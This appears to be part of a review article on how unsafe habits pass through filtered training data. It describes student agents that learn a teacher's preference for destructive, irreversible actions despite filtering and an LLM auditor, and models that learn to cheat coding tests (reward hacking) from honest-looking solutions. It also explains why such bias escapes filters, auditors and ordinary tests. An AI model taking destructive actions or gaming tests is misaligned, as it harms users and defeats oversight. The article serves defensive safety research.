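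The size of the effect is very uncertain. Dang and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, and the students chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the single-reply trials. With results this varied, three runs are too few to estimate the average precisely, and the lowest rate is close to the better-matched control's 6.9%. But all three exceeded 1.2%. Across five combinations of teacher and student, 12 of 15 students chose destructive actions first more often than the same model had before training. Larger Qwen models showed a similar effect, with rates of 33.1% compared with 3.8% at 14 billion parameters, and 22.8% compared with 6.6% at 32 billion.

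The students' scores on general knowledge, science and maths stayed close to those of the original model, so capability tests would not have revealed the bias. The students also usually obeyed an explicit ban on destructive actions, and the bias appeared mainly where the instructions left the choice open.

### Why the filter and the auditor failed

Dang and colleagues next asked a language model to check the filtered logs for hints of deletion or disposal. It removed one episode. The new students chose a destructive action first 41.8% of the time on average, so the audit brought no improvement. The auditor had earlier passed a test with five destructive examples and three harmless ones, too few to show that it would catch subtle hints. Even a perfect auditor might have found nothing, because the biased agent's visible actions were slightly milder than those of the agent that favoured reversible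 actions. A student that simply copied the biased agent's actions should have become more cautious.

They could not find what carried the bias. Writing style perfectly distinguished the biased agent's logs from the untrained model's, but the control agents wrote in the same style, and their students stayed near the original rate in the multi-turn test. The selection of tasks may also have carried the bias, because the teacher's bias affected which tasks survived the filter. In the three runs, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of 400 episodes, and the student with the fewest surviving episodes was the most destructive. This does not prove that selection carried the bias, because a more biased teacher would both lose more episodes and have more bias to pass on. The filter also kept most of the larger models' logs, yet their students still acquired the preference.

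Dang and colleagues suggest that there may be no specific part of the data that carries the unsafe behaviour. When a student starts from the same model as its teacher, learning to write like the teacher may move its parameters towards the teacher's, which could also transfer other habits. Earlier work found that language models can pass on preferences through sequences of unrelated numbers, mainly between models that share a starting point. However, one student in this study came from a different model family, and it also chose destructive actions more often after training, on average 25.5% of the time compared with 16.2% before. One of its three runs fell well below the original rate, so the evidence for transfer between families is weak.

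This weakens the case for filtering in a different way from the image-model results, where a model trained without flagged images still produced unsafe ones. In the agent experiment, the control students also trained on filtered logs, so the difference between them and the biased agent's student came from the source of the logs.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout report a related effect in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. They asked a model to solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat the tests. They kept only honest solutions, removed the encouraging prompt and trained models on the result. GPT-4o then cheated more often than before, although every final answer in its training data was honest.

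The labels seem reliable. The dataset had only 146 examples, and one of the researchers read many of them by hand and removed two or three cheats that an automatic judge had missed. The team had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. The result differed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates of cheating and cheated less after the training. But every model cheated more after this training than after training that kept the encouraging prompt, which fits the results on inoculation prompting.

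Only the final answers were "perfect". Half of the written reasoning mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training on this text teaches a model to reason about the tests even when it solves the problem honestly. Readers proposed training on the answers alone to measure how much the reasoning mattered, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. The post is reasonable evidence that a filter on outcomes can miss harmful reasoning. It is weaker evidence for a hidden influence of the kind Dang and colleagues describe, because a reader could have seen much of the problem in the text.

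### Testing and records of origin

Ordinary tests can miss conditional misalignment almost entirely. If 1% of requests to a model are for Python strings and 22.3% of the answers to those are misaligned, a random sample of 1,000 requests will contain only about two of these misaligned answers. A sample of 1,000 requests for Python strings would contain about 223. An operator who knows where the bad examples came from can test under the same conditions, at night for the driving clone or with coding requests for the language model.

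Dubiński and colleagues suggest that operators without that knowledge widen the standard tests as far as possible, or use tools that look for unintended behaviour arising from the structure of the training data. Internal measurements may also help. The toxic persona component gave a warning at 5% bad data, but Wang and colleagues found it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.

For agents, Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks, and treating the origin of the training data as part of the finished model's safety case. A useful record of that origin would include the model or person that produced each episode and the prompt used, since the honest coding solutions looked much like any others once the encouraging prompt was removed.

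It should also include what the filter removed. In the main agent experiment, the filter deleted between 39% and 84% of the biased agent's episodes, but at most three of 400 episodes from either control agent. Someone who received only the cleaned logs would miss that warning. A low deletion rate would not prove that a teacher was safe, though, given what happened with the larger models.

Records of origin could become cues if they stay in the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this, but an operator can easily keep the origin of each episode in a separate file.

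In all these experiments, researchers built the data to contain one clear fault. Dubiński and colleagues call their training runs a toy setting, though the models they used, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are large commercial ones. Dang and colleagues studied four habits in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models. Real logs contain many faults with weaker and overlapping cues, so the resulting behaviour might depend less sharply on particular cues, or it might just be harder to trace.

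It is also unclear how much of this applies to robots and cars. If emergent misalignment depends on characters that a model has learned from human writing, a driving policy trained only on sensor data has no malicious character to adopt. But it can still learn to link a cue to an unsafe action, because that link follows from the cloning loss and can arise in any log where the unsafe trips share a feature that the safe ones lack.
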